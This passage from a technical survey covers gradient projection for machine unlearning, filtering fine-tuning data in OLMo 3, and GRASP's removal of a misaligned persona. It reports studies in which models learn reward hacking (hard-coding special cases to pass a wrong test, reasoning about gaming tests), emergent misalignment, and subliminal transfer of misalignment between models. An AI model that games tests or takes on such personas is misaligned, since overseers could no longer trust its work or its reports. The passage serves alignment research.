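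Another refinement concerns the samples in the retain batch, because their average can hide a conflict. If two samples have the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1), the average is (1, 0). A gradient of (0, 1) is orthogonal to that average, yet a step with it lowers the first sample's loss and raises the second's by the same amount. Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues (2025), in *Go Beyond Your Means*, propose OrthoGrad, which makes the forget gradient orthogonal to every sample's gradient in the retain batch. A standard matrix routine, QR decomposition, converts the k sample gradients into k directions q₁ to q_k at right angles to one another. The method then subtracts the component along each:

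g′ = g_f − Σ (g_f·qᵢ) qᵢ

There is no sign test, because the aim is to keep every retained sample's loss unchanged. The two samples above would block all movement in two dimensions, but in a network with millions of parameters, k samples rule out at most k dimensions. The full method also adds some of the average retain gradient to the update and trains only a LoRA correction.

Shamsian and colleagues designed OrthoGrad for developers who have only a small part of the training data, and they tested it on speech recognition and image classification rather than on text models. In one test, they trained Whisper-Tiny, a small speech recognizer, to stop transcribing one speaker. Projecting against the average retain gradient gave a word error rate of 29% on other speakers, with a standard deviation of 14 points across five forgotten speakers. Per-sample projection gave 27%, with a standard deviation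 of 0.6 points. Limiting the updates to LoRA reduced the error rate to 16%, and adding the retain gradient reduced it further to 14%, compared with 11% for the original model. Per-sample projection also made forgetting more reliable, with an error rate of 96% on new recordings of the forgotten speaker, compared with 64% when projecting against the average.

OrthoGrad needs extra memory and time for the separate gradients. On one image model, it took about twice as long as GDR-GMA, which projects averaged gradients.

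### When the two gradients are exactly opposed

When the angle φ between the forget gradient g_f and the retain gradient is more than 90 degrees, the projected gradient has length ‖g_f‖ sin φ. That is half the original length at 150 degrees, 17% at 170 degrees, and zero at 180 degrees, where unlearning stops. This is a form of signal starvation, except that the lost signal is for forgetting.

Like PCGrad, GRU can converge to a point where the forget and retain gradients directly oppose each other, instead of to a minimum. Wang and colleagues likewise rely on a new batch to restart training, which works if the gradients oppose each other only because of which samples were drawn. But with exact gradients and small steps, training also naturally ends at such a point. Each update uses up some of the forgetting that doesn't harm the retain set, until the model can't forget more without raising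 the retain loss.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery*, solve this by allowing a little damage. They look for an update direction d as close as possible to g_f that satisfies

g_r·d ≥ −ε

where ε is the tolerance. The retain loss may then rise by up to about ηε per step, where η is the step size. The solution is d = g_f + λg_r, with

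λ = (−g_r·g_f − ε) / ‖g_r‖²

or λ = 0 if this is negative. With ε = 0 this is the ordinary projection. Take g_r = (2, 0) and g_f = (−3, 0), which are exactly opposed. Without tolerance, λ is 1.5 and d is (0, 0). With ε = 1, λ is 1.25 and d is (−0.5, 0), so the forget loss falls by 1.5η while the retain loss rises by η. Mild conflicts, with a dot product between −1 and 0, no longer trigger any projection. Over T steps the retain loss can rise by roughly Tηε in total, so the developer chooses in advance how much capability to risk.

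The method is "implicit" because it never computes the two gradients separately. It trains on the combined loss L_forget + λL_retain. After each step, it raises λ if the retain loss rose faster than the tolerance allows and lowers λ otherwise. The method thus replaces projection with a loss weight that changes during training. Kurin and colleagues use this equivalence between projection and changing loss weights in their argument against PCGrad.

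On a small image classifier that had to forget one category, the implicit version reached 94.3% test accuracy, compared with 93.7% for explicit projection, and took about two-thirds as long. Retraining without the category gave 94.7%, and a fixed weighting of the two losses gave 91.0%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the advantage over explicit projection to a weight that is more stable when batches are noisy. They report only one result for fixed weights, so it is unclear how much of the gap tuning would close.

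Mandal and Gottwald's method, UNO, changes the angle instead. It trains on the retain set and adds a penalty of β cos²φ to the loss, where β is a fixed weight and φ is now the angle between the ordinary loss gradients of the two sets. The penalty pushes the model toward a region where training on the retain set no longer lowers its loss on the forget set. In one experiment, they replaced golden retrievers with labradors in an image generator. The cosine between the two gradients started at about 0.8, so projection would have left only 60% of the gradient's length. After five updates with gradient surgery, the generator still produced golden retrievers 70% of the time, but after five with UNO it produced none. Each UNO step needs second derivatives and took about two and a half times as long as a gradient surgery step, so UNO reduced the total time by only 17%.

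### Results on language models

Of these methods, GRU and the two that Xiao and colleagues test have the fullest results on language models. For TOFU, Wang and colleagues report forget quality, the logarithm of a statistical measure of how closely the model's answers match those of a model that never saw the forgotten authors. A perfect match scores 0. These are the results for Llama-2-7B:

| Method | Forget quality (5% of authors) | Utility | Forget quality (10% of authors) | Utility |
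|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | −32.1 | 0.63 | −48.6 | 0.63 |
| Retraining without the forget set | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Gradient ascent | −16.9 | 0.00 | −14.4 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent with GRU | −3.5 | 0.52 | −12.2 | 0.31 |
| NPO | −10.9 | 0.49 | −8.7 | 0.29 |
| NPO with GRU | −10.0 | 0.54 | −2.5 | 0.46 |

GRU improves both scores in every pair. This can happen despite a trade-off because forget quality measures resemblance to the retrained model, and severe damage reduces that resemblance too. Some of the gain in forget quality therefore comes from doing less damage rather than from forgetting more. Phi-1.5, a smaller model, came closest to matching retraining, with a forget quality of −0.04 using GRU and a variant of NPO, but its utility fell from 0.52 to 0.38.

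Xiao and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B, another open model, on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. They measured retention with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Random guessing would score about 25% on either test. Each method in the table also trains on a retain set of Wikipedia text. SimNPO is a version of NPO that does not use the original model as a reference.

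| Method | Biosecurity questions (lower is better) | MMLU | Cybersecurity questions (lower is better) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 64.4% | 59.8% | 44.4% | 59.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 25.1% | 24.7% | 55.6% |
| Gradient ascent, module-by-module projection | 24.5% | 53.0% | 27.0% | 58.5% |
| Gradient ascent, SAGO | 26.0% | 54.1% | 26.2% | 59.7% |
| SimNPO | 26.1% | 26.7% | 31.4% | 51.4% |
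| SimNPO, module-by-module projection | 28.7% | 56.4% | 31.1% | 57.9% |
| SimNPO, SAGO | 28.2% | 57.4% | 29.1% | 58.3% |

On biosecurity, models unlearned with projection keep about 90% or more of their MMLU score, while those unlearned without it fall to guessing. SAGO adds about another point. However, the unprojected methods are weak baselines. Xiao and colleagues adjusted the loss weights where necessary to match the baseline's forgetting, but they do not report searching for the fixed weights that would have preserved the most capability. Given the experience with PCGrad, a baseline's collapse to guessing is a reason to run that search.

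The choice between whole-model and module-by-module projection matters less. With gradient ascent on biosecurity, the whole-model version scored 51.0% on MMLU, two points below the module-by-module version, with almost the same forgetting. Scores can differ more than that between experimental setups. GRU combined with NPO and retain-set training scored 42.1% on MMLU in Xiao and colleagues' biosecurity comparison, but 50.3% in Wang and colleagues' own WMDP experiments with the same model.

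MMLU is also a poor measure of knowledge close to the forget set. RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, tests such knowledge directly. Xiao and colleagues made LLaMA3-8B forget 50 people and then asked it about others closely related to them. SimNPO with SAGO lowered the score on the forgotten people from 83.2 to 12.9, but it also lowered the score on the related people from 85.1 to 56.9. The model kept 67% of its score on related people, compared with 96% of its MMLU score in the biosecurity test. Projection protects only what the retain set represents, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends heavily on that set's quality.

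### Leakage as the price of retention

Projection protects capability by giving up some forgetting. To first order, a plain step lowers the forget loss by η‖g_f‖², and a projected step lowers it by η‖g_f‖² sin²φ, where φ is the angle between the forget and retain gradients. In Xiao and colleagues' cybersecurity experiment, the cosine of this angle averaged −0.52 during training with projection. At that angle, a projected step achieves 73% as much forgetting as a plain one. Longer training can recover some of the lost forgetting, but not what would come from the part of the forget gradient that directly opposes retention.

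They also measured the cosine similarity between the final update, which includes the retain gradient, and the forget gradient. It averaged 0.50 for the plain sum, 0.29 with projection and 0.17 with SAGO. Similarity to the retain gradient rose from 0.42 for the plain sum to 0.52 with projection and 0.57 with SAGO.

Projection reduced forgetting on some benchmarks. With gradient ascent, it raised accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 24.7% to 27.0%, and with SimNPO on RWKU, it raised the score on the forgotten people from 9.0 to 13.3. In other comparisons, forgetting was no worse or better, partly because Xiao and colleagues tuned their methods to forget about equally before comparing retention.

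A test by Wang and colleagues shows the trade-off more clearly. They blended each unlearned model's parameters with the original model's until utility reached a chosen share of its original value, then measured forget quality. For Phi-1.5, with 5% of the authors to be unlearned, the original model's forget quality was −28.8.

| Utility kept | Gradient ascent | Gradient ascent with GRU |
|---|---|---|
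| 85% | −22.0 | −8.6 |
| 90% | −28.1 | −15.2 |
| 95% | −28.1 | −18.8 |

GRU removes more of the targeted knowledge at every level of utility. Yet raising the utility requirement from 85% to 95% cuts its improvement in forget quality by about half. A developer who needs to keep nearly all of the model's capability must accept that much of the targeted knowledge remains.

### Whether the knowledge returns

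A low score on the forget set can mean that the model has lost the knowledge or only that it no longer expresses it. Ren and colleagues call these removal and suppression, and discuss recent findings that many methods intended to remove knowledge may only suppress it. Further fine-tuning can distinguish the two. If the model relearns the knowledge from a small amount of the forgotten data faster than a model that never had it could learn it, the knowledge was still there.

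Mandal and Gottwald ran this test on image generators, using 20 forgotten images and 50 updates. They compared each unlearned model with one trained only on the retain set. On handwritten digits, the model unlearned with UNO regained the missing digit only 27% as much as the comparison model learned it, and the figure for gradient surgery was 29%. On photographs of faces, the unlearned models regained the forgotten category more strongly than the comparison model learned it, by 36% with UNO and 33% with gradient surgery. The same happened with every other method they tested on faces. These figures come from single runs with 128 generated images per measurement, so they are better evidence that resistance to relearning varies with the data than they are for ranking the methods.

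They also tried membership inference, which uses the loss to predict whether a given image was in the training data. The attack did little better than chance even on the original models, so its failure after unlearning is poor evidence of removal.

*FALCON* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports robust resistance to attempts to recover removed knowledge from language models. Its method projects conflicting gradients, but it also selects which layer to edit and pushes the model's internal representations of the forget set away from their old values, so the result doesn't show that projection alone prevents recovery. None of the GRU or SAGO benchmark scores above involves relearning, so they measure only what the models express.

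### Retraining without the forget set

Retraining is the reference point because the new model never trains on the forget set. Later fine-tuning therefore has no dormant knowledge to revive, and there are no conflicting gradients to resolve. On TOFU, when the forget set was 5% of the authors, retraining kept a utility of 0.60 out of 0.63, more than any projected method in the table.

Even so, retraining does not remove all knowledge of what the forget set contained, because a model can answer some of the questions from other texts or from general knowledge. On MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and books, Wang and colleagues report that the original model scored 45.9 for knowledge of the forget set and the retrained model scored 30.1. Every unlearning method they tried, with or without GRU, scored 0, which shows that the methods removed too much. They also removed knowledge the model was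 meant to keep. The score for that knowledge was 69.0 after retraining, but only 30.7 with the best combination that included GRU and 23.6 without projection.

On quality, these comparisons favor filtering if the developer still has the full training data and the resources to train on it again. A developer may lack either one, especially when adapting a model that another company trained. Shamsian and colleagues tested what happens when only a fraction of the data is available. An image classifier they retrained from scratch on 10,000 retained ImageNet images reached 5.7% test accuracy, compared with 69.8% for the original model. OrthoGrad, which started from the original model and used the same 10,000 images, kept 67.6%.

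## Filtering fine-tuning data in OLMo 3

Retraining without the unwanted data can only remove a behavior if the remaining data doesn't also teach it and the model didn't have it before fine-tuning. In 2026, Rosser and Lee, working under Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, tested how often this holds for ordinary fine-tuning data. They looked for the training examples responsible for seven behaviors of a chat model, removed them and retrained. For every behavior except refusing harmful requests, this generally worked no better than removing examples at random.

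### Scoring 25,000 examples

OLMo 3 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which also publishes the training data. After pretraining, the models go through "mid-training" on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mathematics, code, instruction-following and reasoning, then fine-tuning on example conversations. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the mid-trained 7-billion-parameter model with rank-64 LoRA on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the published fine-tuning set.

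They picked seven behaviors that were more common after fine-tuning than before:

- using bold text and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
- giving answers favorable to the Chinese Communist Party
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

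For each behavior they wrote 100 test questions and a rubric, which another language model used to grade the answers.

Rosser and Lee then used four kinds of method to score every training example for its likely contribution to each behavior. A language model judge rated each example on a rubric from −5 to 5. A probe, a simple classifier, scored examples using the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. They trained the probe on synthetic responses from the two ends of the rubric. Activation-based methods compared how fine-tuning shifted the activations on each example with how it shifted them on questions that bring out the behavior.

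The remaining method, EK-FAC, computes influence scores, which estimate how much an example changed the model's behavior on chosen test questions. An influence score is a refinement of the dot product between the example's gradient g and the behavior's gradient b:

influence = gᵀ H⁻¹ b

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Inverting H exactly is impractical for a large model, so EK-FAC approximates it. *Outlier Gradient Analysis* (Chhabra, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids H by looking for examples with unusual gradients.

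For each method and behavior, Rosser and Lee removed the top-scoring 10% or 25% of examples, retrained from the mid-trained model, and compared the result with a model trained after removing the same number of examples at random.

### Why only refusal was filterable

Targeted removal clearly reduced refusal. In one other case, it only appeared to work. A model retrained without the examples that the probe had linked to ethical frameworks did cite such frameworks less, but it also scored like the mid-trained model on every other behavior, so the retraining had apparently failed to make it an assistant.

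The most surprising result is that removing 10% of the examples did not change how often the model told users their feelings were valid. Only about 0.2% of the examples, or roughly 50, contain "valid" together with a word like "feelings" or "concern", and the 10% cut removes 50 times that many.

For bold text, Rosser and Lee edited the examples instead of discarding them, deleting every double asterisk (the mark that makes text bold) from the training data. This is like projection, since it keeps the content of each sample and removes only the behavior. The share of answers with bold text did not fall.

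They also retrained the model on only coding problems or only reasoning and science problems. Most of the behaviors came back. Bold text and validating feelings were weaker than after full fine-tuning, and only refusal did not increase. A set of coding problems is roughly what a very aggressive filter for political or emotional content would leave, so this run suggests that even the strictest filtering would do very little to prevent most of the behaviors.

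For refusal, the limit is much higher, because coding data alone doesn't teach a model to refuse. Rosser and Lee confirmed this cause by adding the 25% of examples most associated with refusal to the coding set. Refusal returned, and at a higher level than in the model trained with only the top 10% removed.

### A control with a known source

Poor scoring methods could also have produced these results. To check, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Each method removed the 6,000 examples it scored highest. The retrained models gave 100 answers to each of eight questions, and GPT-4o judged whether the answers were misaligned.

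| Removal method | Risky examples removed | Risky examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| Influence scores (EK-FAC) | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation-based | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Language model judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0.00% |
| Perfect labels | 6,000 | 0 | 0.00% |

The judge found 97% of the risky examples. The probe missed nearly a quarter of them but prevented almost as much misalignment. Influence scores beat random removal by only 1.8 percentage points, about one standard error for samples of 800 answers. The activation-based method removed fewer risky examples than influence scores did but left only half as much misalignment. Some risky examples may therefore contribute more to misalignment than others, though differences between single training runs could also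 explain this result.

Filtering works here because the misalignment has only one source. After filtering with perfect labels removes that source, training on the remaining 6,000 conversations produces no misalignment. But in the OLMo experiment, training on the coding problems that remain after extreme filtering still produces most of the behaviors. Before building an elaborate monitor, a developer can therefore test whether filtering can remove a behavior by training on a subset that almost certainly doesn't contain it.

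The control is also easier because half the data is bad, which helps any monitor's precision, and because the risky examples come from a separate dataset on a single topic. Rosser and Lee also knew exactly how many examples to remove. The control shows that the judge and the probe can find a large, distinct group of examples, but they might still miss 50 scattered ones among 25,000.

How complete a filter must be also varies. After the judge filtered the data, 2.7% of the remaining examples were still risky advice, and the model gave no misaligned answers. But *Countdown-Code*, which studies reward hacking in a small mathematics and coding environment, finds that models can learn to hack when as little as 1% of their fine-tuning examples are hacks.

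### Were the behaviors taught or already there?

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for why filtering failed. Fine-tuning may teach the behaviors through a weak signal spread over the whole dataset. Alternatively, the mid-trained model may already have learned one or more assistant personas that include these behaviors, and fine-tuning on almost any assistant data brings them out.

If the persona explanation is right, the mid-trained model should show the behaviors whenever it acts as an assistant. But only 14.5% of its responses were usable as an assistant's answers, compared with 49% after fine-tuning. Rosser and Lee therefore started its reasoning with the word "Okay", and separately compared only the usable answers. Both methods brought the mid-trained model's results closer to the fine-tuned model's on every behavior, except that starting with "Okay" did not increase refusal. The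 gap disappeared for some behaviors but remained for bold text, validating feelings and refusal, the same three that were weaker after training on code alone.

In another test, they took responses from the published OLMo 3 model, cut them off just before the behavior appeared, and had the mid-trained model continue them. They concluded that most of the behaviors were present before fine-tuning, but that fine-tuning had taught the model to refuse and to validate feelings.

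They also repeated some of the experiments on the model from before mid-training, when it could barely act as an assistant. After four times as much fine-tuning, it showed mostly the same behaviors. Filtering worked somewhat better on this model, especially for validating feelings, and training on a single category reproduced the behaviors less fully. This favors the persona explanation, because if coding problems contained a hidden signal for each behavior, the model should learn the behavior from them whether or not it had been through mid-training.

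Validating feelings fits neither explanation well. Fine-tuning apparently taught it, and few examples show it openly, yet it survived filtering in the main experiment. Perhaps the scoring methods missed the important examples. The judge's prompt, for instance, focused on compliance and deference for every behavior. Removing only the 50 or so explicit examples would test this. It's also possible that many examples each contribute a little. *Filter-then-Weight* (Wang, Baghershahi and colleagues, 2026) points out that two examples with the same score can either duplicate or complement each other, so scoring examples one at a time handles this case badly.

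The experiment is small, and Rosser and Lee present the persona explanation as a hypothesis. The published OLMo 3 model gives usable answers 98% of the time, twice as often as their version. The whole dataset is about 100 times larger than the 25,000 examples they used. Fine-tuning on all of it might teach the model new behaviors instead of only bringing out existing ones, and filtering might then matter more. Filtering pretraining data is also a different problem, because no persona exists yet at that stage.

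If the persona explanation is correct, projection would be difficult too, because the direction for a habit would overlap with the direction for the task. The same overlap can occur when every sample in a dataset carries the behavior.

### Perfectly filtered data that still teaches hacking

The OLMo filters may have missed some relevant examples, but a model can learn an unwanted behavior even when every sample passes a careful check. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the visible test cases was wrong. The model could pass every test only by hacking, which here meant writing a special case for the wrong one. With a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request) to pass the tests even if that required a special case, the model hacked 28% of the time.

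Azarbal and colleagues sampled ten attempts per problem, selected honest ones, and used a language model judge to remove any remaining hacks. They then checked by hand and removed two or three hacks the judge had missed, leaving 146 honest solutions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these solutions without the prompt that had encouraged hacking.

The fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems from the same task. Training on the honest solutions with the prompt still in place reduced hacking.

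The samples included the model's reasoning, but the filter had checked only the answers. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In one passage, the model considered working around the wrong test before writing a correct solution. Fine-tuning trains on every token, so such a sample makes both the honest answer and the thoughts about gaming the tests more likely. Without the prompt, the model learns to have these thoughts in response to an ordinary request. Screening rollouts only by their outcomes would also miss such reasoning.

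The same 146 samples also increased hacking in GPT-4o. They reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, but by less than training with the prompt did. Azarbal and colleagues conclude that the readable content of the reasoning is at least partly responsible, because a hidden signal specific to GPT-4o-mini should not affect other models.

They also report that training on honest solutions without the prompt led to nearly as much hacking as training on hacks with it. A commenter objected that this comparison is misleading, because a model that always sees the prompt during training can learn to hack only when told to. The experiment covers one small task and a multiple-choice version of it. Azarbal agreed that training on the answers without the reasoning would be a valuable test of how much the reasoning matters. The post says that this mechanism is "almost certainly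 not" why leading models hack today.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a trait can pass from one model to another through data with no readable trace of it. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output containing anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on the rest. The student came to prefer owls. According to the summary by Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, students also inherited misalignment from a misaligned teacher's numbers, code or reasoning.

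Later work shows that the effect is real but depends on how the student is trained and tested. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a student on 10,000 number sequences from a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had told to love wolves. Training with rank-32 LoRA raised the share of the student's answers about favorite animals that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%. The share was only 9.1% at rank 4 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the parameters. It also nearly disappeared when the test used a different system prompt from training. With an empty system prompt, the rank-32 student mentioned wolves 12.9% of the time.

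They found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, but Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's models. OpenAI does not publish details of its fine-tuning procedure, so it is unclear whether the same limits apply there.

Subliminal learning is also most consistent when teacher and student share a base model, though *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models if the queries cover many topics. If unrelated models wrote OLMo's fine-tuning examples, hidden signals are a less likely source of its habits, but they are still possible when the chat data is that broad.

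Better text filters cannot solve this problem. Askin and colleagues had the student write its own responses to harmless prompts, while a misaligned teacher supplied only the probability of each token. The student still became misaligned, and more strongly than when it trained on text the teacher had written. The rest of the dataset also matters. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that samples with little effect on their own can have a large effect in combination.

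Interventions within a sample look more promising. According to Nief and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues traced the transfer to a few tokens where the student and teacher would make different predictions. Leaving those tokens out of the loss eliminated the transfer while keeping the rest of each sample. Gradients may also reveal traits that aren't visible in the text. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) gave teachers a trait by adding a fixed vector to their activations, and found that the gradients of the resulting data correlated with that vector.

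### Discarding samples with large gradients

A filter based on gradients can also work without a monitor for the unwanted behavior. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, address the loss of safety training when a developer fine-tunes a model on harmless data. Their filter measures only the length of each sample's gradient:

1. Compute the loss of every sample in the batch, and drop those more than one standard deviation from the mean.
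2. Compute the length of the gradient for each remaining sample.
3. Train on the samples closest to the median length, keeping 20% of the original batch.

They fine-tuned three models on four datasets in sequence: general instructions, school mathematics (GSM8K), medical questions and reading comprehension. They measured safety by the attack success rate, the share of 520 harmful requests that received an unsafe answer. Filtering lowered the average rate over the four stages from 36.7% to 10.2% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 44.2% to 18.3% on Llama-3.1-8B.

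The drawback is clearest in the results for Qwen3-4B. O-LoRA, a method in the same comparison, keeps all the samples but learns each task in directions orthogonal to those of earlier tasks, so it is related to gradient projection.

| Method (Qwen3-4B) | Attack success rate | GSM8K right after training on it | GSM8K after all four datasets | Average task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.6% | 76.6% | 40.4% | 54.2% |
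| Random subset | 11.8% | 76.6% | 37.8% | 55.0% |
| O-LoRA | 6.8% | 77.2% | 52.9% | 58.8% |
| Gradient-length filter | 6.0% | 69.9% | 61.8% | 58.1% |

The filter lowered mathematics accuracy by 6.7 percentage points, measured immediately after training on mathematics. It also lowered accuracy on medical questions by 1.8 to 4.3 points on all three models, measured right after training on those questions. But later training did less damage to what the model had learned, and Qwen3's final mathematics accuracy was much higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. Filtering made training take 1.5 times as long, compared with 1.03 times for O-LoRA.

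Some of the safety benefit comes from training on less data. Training on a random subset gave almost half of the filter's improvement on Qwen3 and Llama, and about a fifth on Qwen2.5. O-LoRA nearly matched the filter's safety on Qwen3 with no immediate loss in mathematics, but on Qwen2.5 it was less safe than the filter (16.5% against 10.2%) and worse at the tasks (55.7% against 60.9%).

In the general instruction data, samples with large gradients were mostly harmless ones with short answers, so the filter doesn't identify harmful content. Their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for samples near the median. Bach and colleagues suggest that these samples have large gradients because the model normally gives longer answers. A developer who wants short answers would therefore lose many of the samples that teach the model to give them.

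Gradient clipping, which limits the length of an update, is not an adequate substitute, since it only reduced the attack success rate on Qwen2.5 to 31.2%. Clipping usually applies to the whole batch, so samples with large gradients still dominate the direction of the update.

Bach and colleagues also tested whether large gradients point back toward the weights the model had before safety training. In parts of the final layer, large gradients pointed that way slightly more than moderate ones did. But over all parameters, their cosine similarity with that direction was only about 0.006, so projecting it out would leave the gradients almost unchanged.

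## GRASP: projecting a shared direction out of fine-tuning

When every training example carries the unwanted behavior, as in the insecure-code dataset, filtering leaves nothing to train on. (In Rosser and Lee's finance control, half the examples were clean.) For this harder case, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, of Spotify and University College London, propose GRASP ("gradient projection of associated spurious patterns"). It finds a direction that the examples share and projects it out of every gradient, without needing labels for the unwanted behavior.

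Their reasoning starts with how the insecure-code dataset came about. Its makers told a model to write code with vulnerabilities that a malicious actor had concealed. That instruction determined both the task, writing vulnerable code, and the persona behind it, so the two always occur together in the data. The persona then spreads to other topics because a model's answer depends on which persona it adopts:

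P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | prompt, persona) × P(persona | prompt)

The sum runs over all the personas the model could adopt. Fine-tuning on examples that share one persona makes that persona more likely for every prompt, including prompts unrelated to code. GRASP is meant to block this increase while still letting the model learn the task.

### The three stages

A weight matrix W turns a layer's input x into the output Wx, and fine-tuning adds a change ΔW to it. Singular value decomposition writes this change as a sum of simple terms:

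ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u and v is a vector of length one, and the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on run from largest to smallest. Applied to an input x, the first term gives σ₁(v₁·x)u₁. In other words, it measures how much of v₁ the input contains and adds a proportional amount of u₁ to the output. GRASP assumes that this largest term is the persona. It works in three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA in the ordinary way, persona included.
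2. For each weight matrix, compute the top singular vectors u and v of ΔW. Keep these and discard the fine-tuned model.
3. Fine-tune the original model again on the same data. At every step, replace each matrix's gradient G with G′ = G − (uᵀGv) uvᵀ.

Stage 3 applies the usual projection formula with b = uvᵀ, a matrix of length one. If u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), for example, uvᵀ has a 1 in its top right corner and zeros elsewhere, so GRASP sets the top right entry of the gradient to zero and leaves the other three unchanged. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues apply this separately to 448 matrices in a 32-billion-parameter model, seven in each of 64 layers.

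The projection adds almost no computation to a training step, but the full method requires at least two fine-tuning runs instead of one.

### Assumptions and theorems

Besides splitting each example's gradient into a persona part and a task part, the theory makes three assumptions about each weight matrix:

1. **The persona is coherent.** Its part of example i's gradient is αᵢu_S v_Sᵀ, where the unit vectors u_S and v_S are the same for every example. Only the strength αᵢ varies. It is always positive and has the average ᾱ.
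2. **The task is complex.** Its average gradient μ spreads evenly over r directions, so no single direction holds more than ‖μ‖/√r of it. Insecure code, for instance, includes database injection, buffer overflows and passwords written into the code. Each example also adds independent noise of typical size τ.
3. **The persona is surprising.** ᾱ is much larger than ‖μ‖, and also much larger than τ/√N, where N is the number of examples. The argument is that a pretrained model already expects code to look roughly like code, but has no reason to expect malice behind it, so the malice produces larger gradients.

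The identification theorem states how closely the top singular vectors match the persona:

|u₁·u_S| × |v₁·v_S| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ‖/(ᾱ√r) − O(τ/(ᾱ√N))

The left side is 1 for a perfect match. The proof treats ΔW as proportional to the sum of the example gradients, in which the persona parts add up to Nᾱu_S v_Sᵀ. No single task direction can contribute more than N‖μ‖/√r, and the noise grows only with √N. The top singular vectors must therefore lie near u_S and v_S, since any other pair would give a smaller singular value.

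By the selective ablation theorem, projection then removes all of the persona's gradient except for errors of order ‖μ‖/(ᾱ√r) and 1/√N, and removes at most a fraction of order 1/√r of the task's average gradient. With r = 100, that fraction is 10%. The removed piece is at right angles to what remains, so the task gradient keeps at least √(1 − 0.01), or 99.5%, of its length. A loss this large occurs only if uvᵀ coincides with one of the task's hundred directions.

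The guarantees weaken quickly for simpler tasks. The following figures assume that ᾱ is five times ‖μ‖ and ignore the noise:

| Task directions (r) | Largest task component lost | Smallest match with the persona |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.96 |
| 25 | 20% | 0.92 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.60 |

With a match of 0.96, projection still leaves 28% of the length of the persona's gradient, since √(1 − 0.96²) = 0.28. The identification theorem alone therefore cannot support the claim that projection removes almost all of that gradient. The paper's appendix supports the claim with a version of the theorem for personas that occupy several directions, which bounds the angles directly. For r = 100, it limits the remainder to about 3%.

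The measured singular values suggest that the experiments were further from the ideal. On average, σ₁ was 2.3 times σ₂ in the medical experiment and 2.8 times in the political one. Under the paper's model, σ₂ cannot exceed the combined size of the task and noise terms. At a ratio of 2.3, the two terms that the identification theorem subtracts must therefore add up to at least 0.6, so the minimum match it guarantees is at most 0.4. This is a worst case, so the true match may be much better, but the evidence for that has to come from the model's behavior.

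### Insecure code

The first experiment fine-tunes Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on the insecure-code dataset. The skill to preserve is writing vulnerable code, which stands in for whatever a developer might legitimately want to teach. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues measure this skill on 1,000 held-out coding prompts, and measure misalignment with 100 answers to each of eight general questions. They report the share of misaligned answers with incoherent answers included and with them excluded.

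The table also includes two other methods. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) edits the model's activations during training instead of its gradients. The labeled-direction method projects gradients as GRASP does, but gets its direction from labeled answers. A judge model labels the answers of an ordinary fine-tuned model as aligned or misaligned, and the direction is the difference between the two groups' average activations.

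| Method | Misaligned, coherent answers only | Misaligned, all answers | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | not reported | not reported | 39.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, 2 epochs | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, directions from principal components | 0.5% | not reported | 84.8% |
| CAFT, directions from a sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | not reported | 87.3% |
| Labeled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 1.0% | 78.8% |
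| Labeled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

After three epochs (passes through the data), the GRASP model reaches 98% of the ordinary model's final score and 97% of its gain over the original model. But it learns more slowly, with only 86% of that gain after two epochs, so the projection requires roughly one extra epoch on top of the discarded first run. The score combines easy and hard coding prompts, so we can't tell from it whether learning is slower mainly on the hard ones.

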